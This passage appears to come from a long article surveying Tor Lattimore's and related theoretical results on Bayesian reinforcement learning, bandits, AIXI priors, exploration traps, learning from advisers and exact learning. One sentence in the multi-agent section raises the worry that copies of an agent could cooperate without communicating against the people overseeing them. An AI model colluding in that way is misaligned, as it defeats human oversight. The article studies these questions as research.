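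Now suppose that an environment ρ in this set and the true environment μ make noticeably different predictions about the optimal policy of some environment in the set. The agent follows that policy often enough to keep seeing the difference. But a Bayesian agent's predictions about the results of its own behaviour converge to the truth, so the difference must disappear. For a typical draw ρ, it follows that

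value in μ of μ's best policy ≈ value in ρ of μ's best policy ≤ value in ρ of ρ's best policy ≈ value in μ of ρ's best policy.

The agent may have drawn a false environment, but the policy it follows is nearly optimal in the true one.

This result is convergence in mean. Leike and colleagues give an example where convergence with probability 1 fails. In their example, staying put gives a reward of 1/2 per step. A two-step detour gives no reward itself, but in world k it leads to a reward of 1 from step k onwards. In the true world, the detour never leads to that reward. Each attempt rules out all the worlds in which the detour should already have worked, but worlds in which it starts working later keep their weight, so the agent will eventually draw one of them and try again.

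With a discount factor of 0.9, turning back after the first step of a detour is worth 0.45, while carrying on is worth at most 0.405. The agent carries on anyway because it has committed to the best policy for the world it sampled. Such detours become less likely at any given step, so the expected gap from the optimal value goes to zero, but with probability 1 they never stop. Thompson sampling is therefore not strongly optimal. Inq later met that standard for bounded horizons.

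Convergence in mean and weak optimality both allow infinitely many bad mistakes, but neither implies the other. Leike and colleagues left open whether their agent is also weakly optimal. Unlike the result for BayesExp, their theorem holds for any effective horizon, including one that grows in proportion to the agent's age.

Thompson sampling explores only by trying policies that would be optimal in some plausible world, so it may never learn what other policies would do. It can also explore too much. Suppose there are 100 possible worlds and 101 options. The first option always gives a reward of 0.99. Of the other 100 options, one gives 1 and the rest give 0, and the one that gives 1 is different in each world. Over 100 steps, an agent that always takes the first option loses 1 unit compared with the best choice. Thompson sampling tries about 50 options on average before it finds the best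 one, and loses about 50 units.

### When mistakes can be repaired

This comparison uses regret, the total reward lost by learning. By this measure, an algorithm learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than time, so that its average loss per step goes to zero. No agent can guarantee this in every environment. If one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other to 0 forever, an agent that can't tell them apart may choose the wrong one and lose 1 at every later step.

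Leike and colleagues rule out such cases with an assumption called recoverability. Suppose two agents face the same world, and one acts optimally until step t while the other acts as badly as possible. Both act optimally from then on. The world is recoverable if the difference in their expected values goes to zero as t grows. In a recoverable world, any agent whose expected gap from the optimal value goes to zero, such as Thompson sampling, has regret that grows more slowly than time. This result also requires that the discount weights are positive, never increase and give a horizon that becomes negligible compared with the agent's age.

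Geometric discounting makes recoverability a very strong assumption. Suppose a mistake always takes five steps to repair, with no reward in the meantime. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent can lose up to 41 per cent of the remaining weight, and this share doesn't shrink as the agent ages. Leike and colleagues suggest giving the reward at time t the weight e^(−√t)/√t instead. Half the remaining weight then lies in about the next 139 steps at age 10,000 and the next 1,387 at age one million. Because this horizon grows, five lost steps matter less and less, though the horizon still shrinks as a share of the agent's age.

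Low regret does not imply asymptotic optimality, however. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1, another gives 0, and an agent chooses the worse option only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes 20 mistakes in the first million steps, but with geometric discounting, the gap between its value and the optimal value returns to at least 1 − g at every mistake, where g is the discount factor.

### Counting the mistakes

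None of these theorems limits how long the agent can take to learn. To get such a limit, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the true environment is one of N known candidates. The candidates can still be random, depend on the whole history and contain traps. The sample complexity is a limit on the number of steps at which the agent's value falls more than ε short of the best possible, and it must hold with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever candidate is true. Value here is the plain discounted sum of rewards, which can be as high as 1/(1 − g).

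Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL) looks for the policy whose value differs most between two of the remaining candidate environments. If the difference is more than ε/4, MERL follows that policy for about one horizon and compares the reward it collects with both predictions. It rejects a candidate once that candidate's accumulated errors are too large to blame on chance. If the difference is ε/4 or less, MERL follows the best policy for the first candidate left on its list. MERL tests predictions of total reward rather than single transitions because histories never recur.

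MERL's sample complexity is of order

N / (ε²(1 − g)³) × log²(N / (δε(1 − g))),

which grows with N as N log² N. Lattimore and colleagues also give a class of environments in which no algorithm can do better than N/(ε²(1 − g)³) × log(1/δ), up to a constant. In general, then, a learner has to pay separately for nearly every candidate it must rule out.

An infinite class can still be learnable if it is compact. The distance between two environments is the largest difference in a policy's value between them, over all policies and histories. In a compact class, finitely many balls of radius ε cover all the environments, for any ε > 0. The learner can treat each ball as a single candidate because the environments in it differ too little to matter, so N becomes the number of balls.

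The class of all computable environments is not compact. It contains the environments from the 2011 proof, in which three "down" moves in a row unlock a reward, but only after some date T. Any two of these environments with different dates have clearly different prospects after some history, so finitely many small balls cannot cover them all. An agent that tests for the change ever more rarely will take longer to notice it the later it comes, and one that continues to test often will make endless mistakes if it never comes, so no single limit on the number of mistakes holds for every T.

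The bound for compact classes can be loose. For Markov decision processes, covering the class with balls gives a bound that grows exponentially with the number of states, though the true dependence is at most quadratic. In 2012 Lattimore and Hutter proved a bound of order SA/(ε²(1 − g)³), up to logarithmic factors, for processes with S states, A actions, discount factor g and accuracy ε, assuming that each action leads to at most two possible next states.

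*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) improved on MERL with a new version of BayesExp. The algorithm explores if some remaining candidate's predictions differ from the Bayesian mixture's by more than a fixed threshold under a policy that is optimal for some candidate or for the mixture. After each exploration phase, it adds the squared difference to every candidate's score and rejects candidates whose score passes a limit. The true environment's score probably stays below the limit, because the mixture soon learns to predict that environment well. Each phase adds at least a fixed amount to some candidate's score, so the number of phases is at most N times the number of such additions needed to reject one candidate.

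This version learns from observations as well as rewards, and it updates every candidate's score after each phase, whereas MERL tests only two candidates at a time. Its bound grows as N log N, and a new lower bound matches it up to a factor of log(1/(ε(1 − g))). In the worlds behind the lower bound, the better of two actions changes at one of N possible dates. One action gives no information, so the agent must test the other at each date. To be right at all N dates with probability 1 − δ, it needs about log(N/δ)/ε² tests at each date.

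The new bound is much smaller than MERL's but still very large. With ten candidates, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of one tenth of the highest possible value and 90 per cent confidence, MERL's guarantee allows about 12 trillion bad steps, and the new one about 160 million. BayesExp can do far better when the candidates are easy to tell apart. In a bandit with ten options, where the best beats the others by 0.4, it makes at most about 1,550 mistakes with the same confidence, while the general bound would allow about 3.5 million at a tolerance of 0.1.

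Lattimore and colleagues also see a flaw in sample complexity as a standard. An agent that jumps straight into a trap makes no further mistakes, since every action there is equally bad. In some artificial classes of environments, the algorithm with the lowest sample complexity would do this.

### The price of exploration in a bandit

In a bandit, actions do not change the future, so there are no traps and theorists can calculate exactly how much reward exploration loses. Suppose each payoff has random noise with variance 1, and one option is worse than the best by Δ. Any algorithm that learns reliably on every such problem must lose at least about (2/Δ) ln n on that option over n rounds, when n is large, and good algorithms achieve this limit. With two options that differ by 0.1, the loss is 20 ln n, or about 276 units of reward in a million rounds.

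Two principles lie behind most of these algorithms. One is Thompson sampling, and the other is optimism, which means choosing the option with the highest payoff that the data still allow. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, showed that both can fail in a slightly harder problem, the linear bandit. Each option is a known list of numbers, x, and its average payoff is the inner product of x with an unknown list θ. Trying one option can therefore provide information about another. In this example θ is (1, 0), though the learner doesn't know it:

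| Option | x | Average payoff | Loss per play |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| C | (0.99, 0.02) | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A and C are so similar that the learner would need about 20,000 ln n plays of C to compare them directly. Each play loses 0.01 units of reward, for a total of 200 ln n, or about 2,760 units in a million rounds. But C can be better than A only if the second number in θ is greater than 1/2, and playing B measures that number directly. About 8 ln n plays of B are enough to tell whether it is. Each loses 1 unit, for a total of about 110 units in a million rounds.

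An optimistic learner plays B a few times, concludes that B cannot be the best option and stops playing it, without considering what B could reveal about C. In the general proof, α is a constant that sets how cautious the learner is, and C is (1 − ε, 8αε). The best strategy plays B about 128α² ln n times, while an optimistic learner stops after about 4α ln n. For α = 2, these are 512 ln n and 8 ln n plays. The optimistic learner has to get the remaining information from C, and the reward it loses by doing so is of order (1/ε) ln n. As ε shrinks, this loss grows without limit, while the best strategy's loss stays the same. Thompson sampling fails for a similar reason, because after a modest number of plays it almost never draws a θ that makes B look best.

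These results concern very large n. Lattimore and Szepesvári acknowledge that both principles are close to optimal in the worst case, and they call their own optimal strategy "extraordinarily naive". It plays a small set of options to estimate θ, calculates how often to play each option, and switches to a standard algorithm if the estimates prove wrong. But the weakness of optimism and Thompson sampling also appears in finite simulations. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) tests several algorithms on this kind of three-option problem, and its new methods perform much better than standard versions of both.

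One of those new methods does about as well as information-directed sampling, which weighs the reward an action is expected to lose against the information it is expected to provide, and so has a reason to play B. Lattimore has worked on this idea and on partial monitoring, a harder problem in which the learner may not see the reward even of the action it takes. In 2020 Lattimore, Johannes Kirschner and Andreas Krause published a single algorithm without tuning parameters for a linear version of that problem. *Bandit Algorithms* (2020), which Lattimore wrote with Szepesvári, is a textbook on the whole field. His second book, *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2026), covers problems with a continuous range of options and a bowl-shaped loss, where the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. These problems get harder as the number of dimensions, d, grows. In 2020 Lattimore reported reducing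 one factor in the known regret bound from d^9.5 to d^2.5, which makes that factor ten million times smaller in ten dimensions.

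## What do the results mean for AI safety, and what has Lattimore said?

An asymptotic guarantee does not limit the damage an agent may do while it learns. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged in 2011 that an agent still counts as optimal if it enters a "hell" state, a trap with terrible rewards. They thought this was probably unavoidable for any learning algorithm in a world with irreversible mistakes.

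Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, but taking action b once makes the reward 0 from then on. An agent that takes b at step 10 earns 9 units of reward over the first million steps, out of a possible million. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap between its value and the best possible value rises from 0.39 at step 1 to 1 at step 10. From step 11 onwards the gap is 0, because no policy can earn anything. The average gap over the first million steps is 0.0000065, so the agent meets both the weak and the strong standard in this environment.

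A designer could drop these standards and let the agent judge which risks are worth taking. AIXI does this, but its judgement depends on the weights it starts with.

### How a bad prior misleads AIXI

AIXI's initial weights, its prior, depend on which universal computer defines the length of a program. For Solomonoff's predictor, a different choice of computer changes the number of errors by at most a constant. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

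Leike and Hutter take any computable policy, for example one that does nothing, and add a special world to AIXI's mixture. This world behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent does anything else. In one version of the construction, AIXI gives this world about 91 per cent of the weight and the ordinary mixture 9 per cent. Both make the same predictions while the agent follows the policy, so nothing it observes can change these weights. Deviating is worth at most about 0.09, because only the ordinary mixture gives any reward for it. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can make AIXI predict only every third bit correctly, while random guesses would be right half the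 time.

A designer who accepted only universal computers that can simulate a standard one with a short extra program would not exclude all such priors, since the dogmatic computer in this example needs only 4 extra bits. Leike and Hutter add that under a test like this, the choice of standard computer would still be arbitrary.

The result undermines the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Shane Legg and Hutter had defined an agent's intelligence as its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior, but under another prior its score can be close to 0, and an agent that does nothing can score almost the maximum.

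AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property. If a second policy does better than the first in some environment, it must at some point choose a different action, and in some computable environment that action leads to a reward of 0 forever while the first policy's action leads to a reward of 1 forever.

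Weak asymptotic optimality does not depend on the prior, and BayesExp achieves it. Leike and Hutter doubted that it was a good goal, however, because BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

Cohen, Catt and Hutter built Inq, the strongly optimal agent, in 2019. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), they proved that such agents explore too much to survive in a dangerous world.

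Their theorem assumes that the true world contains no "heaven", so the agent's value never approaches 1, the highest possible. If a strongly optimal agent acts in such a world, each event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some situation that a program can recognise recurs forever, and some computable plan of fixed length, carried out from there, causes the event with at least a fixed probability ε > 0.

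If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either is eventually destroyed or loses any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose that ability without losing many others. A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents, but it requires the dangerous situation to recur in a positive share of all steps.

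The proof extends the two-worlds argument of 2011. Suppose an agent keeps passing an unlabelled button but stops pressing it after 50 presses. A second computable world is identical to the true one, except that the 51st press brings a reward of 1 forever. In that world, the agent would stay noticeably below the best possible value. An optimal agent must therefore keep pressing the button, and the same argument applies to every other computable plan. If each press has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving is 37 per cent after 100 presses and 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

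The proof needs the assumption about heaven because an agent that already earns almost 1 has almost nothing to gain from the button. But Cohen and colleagues write that BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling try everything even if the assumption fails. (They count Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, although the 2016 proof establishes only convergence in mean.)

The theorem gives no estimate of how soon the disaster comes. Destruction also isn't guaranteed if the danger of each attempt shrinks towards zero, because it then counts as inaccessible even though it remains possible. An agent that made its surroundings ever safer might therefore survive.

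AIXI can avoid this fate because it may stop exploring. In an example from the paper, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another action gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. Testing the second action early is worthwhile, but if the agent tests it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103, and the agent never tries it again. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable.

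In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked why it did not recommend Bayesian optimality instead of asymptotic optimality. Cohen replied that how much a Bayesian agent explores depends on its prior, and that almost every policy is optimal for some prior. A Bayesian agent handles the conflict between learning and safety less badly than an asymptotically optimal one, but nobody can say that it will strike the right balance. Cohen therefore argued for a theory of "parenting", in which people guide an agent, possibly a Bayesian one, towards situations where this conflict is less severe. The paper compares this to childhood, when parents try to make sure a child can break an arm but not its neck.

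Another participant thought that an agent with a good model of the world can sometimes explore safely, by experimenting where it is unsure of the reward but confident that nothing irreversible will happen, as people do when they try a new food. A third pointed out that the theorem requires success even in worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow. Cohen answered that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force an agent either to give up some knowledge or to risk destruction.

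These objections remove the requirement that the agent succeed in every computable world, and the theorem does not apply without it. But the agent then needs reliable beliefs about which actions are irreversible, and the dogmatic prior shows how wrong such beliefs can be.

### Learning from an adviser

An agent can also ask someone who knows where the traps are. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies an agent that can hand any single decision to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action, but may otherwise perform badly. For example, an agent that knows either a or b is a trap can delegate its first decision. If the adviser plays a, the agent learns that a is safe.

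Kosoy's algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling whose hypotheses cover the adviser as well as the world. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses that remain plausible. If at least one implies that the adviser would never take the action, the algorithm lets the adviser decide.

This gives a limit on regret even in worlds with traps. If the agent's horizon, 1/(1 − g), becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on total regret grows about 1,000-fold and the number of delegations about tenfold. The agent therefore loses a smaller share of the available reward as its horizon grows. But the theorem covers only a finite list of Markov decision processes with finitely many states, and the designer must tune the algorithm to a particular discount factor.

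Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee for the class of all computable worlds. Mentee is more likely to let a mentor act when it expects to learn more from it. When Mentee acts itself, it follows the plan with the highest expected reward. If the effective horizon is bounded and Mentee's hypotheses include the mentor's true policy, its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it lets the mentor act goes to zero.

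The researchers tested Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid where an agent that enters a trap loses 30 units of reward at every later step. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than BayesExp, Inq, the Thompson sampling agent and its own mentor, and it deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps.

Mentee's guarantee is relative only to its mentor, whereas Kosoy's is relative to the best possible policy. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee may still enter a trap when it acts on its own based on a mistaken prediction.

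### Several learning agents in one world

An agent's world may also contain other agents that are learning about it. Bayesian agents can learn to predict each other if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each initially gives some weight to the others' actual policies. This condition is hard to meet because each agent's best policy depends on its beliefs about the others.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two players repeat this game, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown step, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to this belief is a policy of the same kind, so the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. If they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the policies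 they consider. Adding it would change their beliefs and could make yet another policy the best reply.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, constructed a large class of policies that includes best replies to its own members. These policies can consult a reflective oracle, like the one that can support AIQI's guarantee. If a program queries the oracle about which of two outputs the program is more likely to give, and then gives the other, the oracle returns each answer with probability one half. No program can compute such an oracle exactly, but a program can approximate it ever more closely, though it does not determine how close each approximation is.

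A grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know the rules of the game, because a Bayesian player may avoid an action that it wrongly thinks is dangerous and never discover its mistake. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling. Relying on the theorem that Lattimore helped to prove, they show that for every ε > 0, Thompson samplers converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes a class of strategies for any computable game. Some of them converge to such an equilibrium even in an unknown game, and a program can approximate them ever more closely.

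An equilibrium can be a bad outcome. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players may settle on cooperation or on permanent defection. The theorem also doesn't rule out that they do each other irreparable harm before they settle, because it measures each player's value from its present position.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, drops the Nash equilibrium assumption that each player's choice is independent of the others' choices. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves, whereas AIXI treats its own policy as separate from the world it predicts. They predict their own actions as well as their observations and rewards. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

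Suppose two copies of an AI system play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A standard agent defects, because it gets more by defecting whatever the other copy does. An agent that expects its copy to match its choice with probability p values cooperation at 3p and defection at 5 − 4p, so it cooperates if p exceeds 5/7. Causal decision theorists object that the choice does not influence the copy. Meulemans and colleagues defend the agent's reasoning, and argue that a preference for simple universes supports it, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with dissimilar agents.

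They prove that agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth converge to behaviour that is nearly optimal according to those beliefs. As an alternative to the reflective oracle, they also construct a predictor that can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. The implications for safety are mixed, because copies of an agent that can cooperate without communicating could also cooperate against the people overseeing them.

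### Lattimore's case for exact learning

Lattimore did not write the papers on bad priors, curiosity, advisers or groups of agents, and their conclusions about safety are not his. His own published argument is about mistakes in reasoning. In *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György et al., 2025), he and his co-authors argue that a system meant to reason reliably should aim to be right on every well-formed input, not just on average. His co-authors are András György, Nevena Lazić and Csaba Szepesvári, all at Google DeepMind.

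Let ℓ(x, θ) be the expected loss on input x of a model with parameters θ. Ordinary statistical learning tries to minimise

the average of ℓ(x, θ) over inputs x drawn from some distribution.

Exact learning tries to minimise

the largest value of ℓ(x, θ) over all inputs x.

Suppose a model must learn to compare two 32-bit numbers, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The rules "left is greater than right" and "left is greater than or equal to right" disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens in about one in 4.3 billion random pairs. A model that learns the wrong rule has an average loss of almost 0 but a worst-case loss of 1. György and colleagues prove that with fewer than about 2.1 billion random examples, every learner has at least a one in four chance of failing on one of the two rules. Like the unlucky agent in the 2011 proof, the learner cannot distinguish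 two possibilities until it sees a case where they differ.

Well-chosen examples can make the problem much easier. One simple kind of learner places the boundary between the two answers as far as possible from the nearest examples. György and colleagues prove that 130 well-chosen examples are enough to teach this learner the correct comparison rule. They expect a neural network to do very poorly with so few.

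Requiring an agent to succeed in every case is dangerous when it has to discover the rules of its world by trial and error. This is less dangerous in deductive reasoning, where the learner already has the rules and a wrong answer during training need not do lasting harm.

In one experiment, György and colleagues trained a language model on small logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules, such as "if frail then grumpy", and asks whether a statement follows. The training puzzles came from a generator that picks facts and rules at random and then works out what is true. A second generator first decides what is true and then picks facts and rules to match. Earlier researchers had found that a model trained to near-perfect accuracy on either kind of puzzle did not generalize to the other. When György and colleagues also trained their model to write out each step of its reasoning, it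 scored 1.0 on new puzzles of the first kind and 0.999 on the second. The second score falls short of exact learning, and a perfect score on a sample of puzzles does not prove that a model would solve all of them.

György and colleagues argue briefly in the paper that exactness "becomes a safety concern" as models become more capable and societies give them more agency, because even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could lead to catastrophe. This is part of their reply to the objection that existing methods are working and may gradually remove the remaining errors. They add that naming the real goal could speed up progress even if developers keep their current methods.

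Another objection is that nobody could verify exactness, since fully testing the comparison rule for 32-bit numbers would require 2^64 inputs. They reply that researchers can develop formal verification methods, and that the goal is useful even where verification is hard. A critic could also propose leaving the reasoning to a symbolic system, which makes no logical errors. They accept that this works for games and formal mathematics, but elsewhere a learned model must first translate the problem into symbols. In one system they cite, the translation was correct 76 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of problems and 46 per cent on unfamiliar ones.

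György and colleagues' evidence that models reason badly dates from mid-2025, and some of it was already old by then. It includes failures at counting and at simple puzzles about family relations, and a test in which GPT-4 solved 0.6 per cent of travel-planning problems. They acknowledge that reported failures often disappear in newer models, but note that people have kept finding new ones of the same kind.

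Failures of older models cannot show how well current ones reason. But the result about the two comparison rules does not depend on those failures, because it applies to every learner that sees only random examples, however capable.
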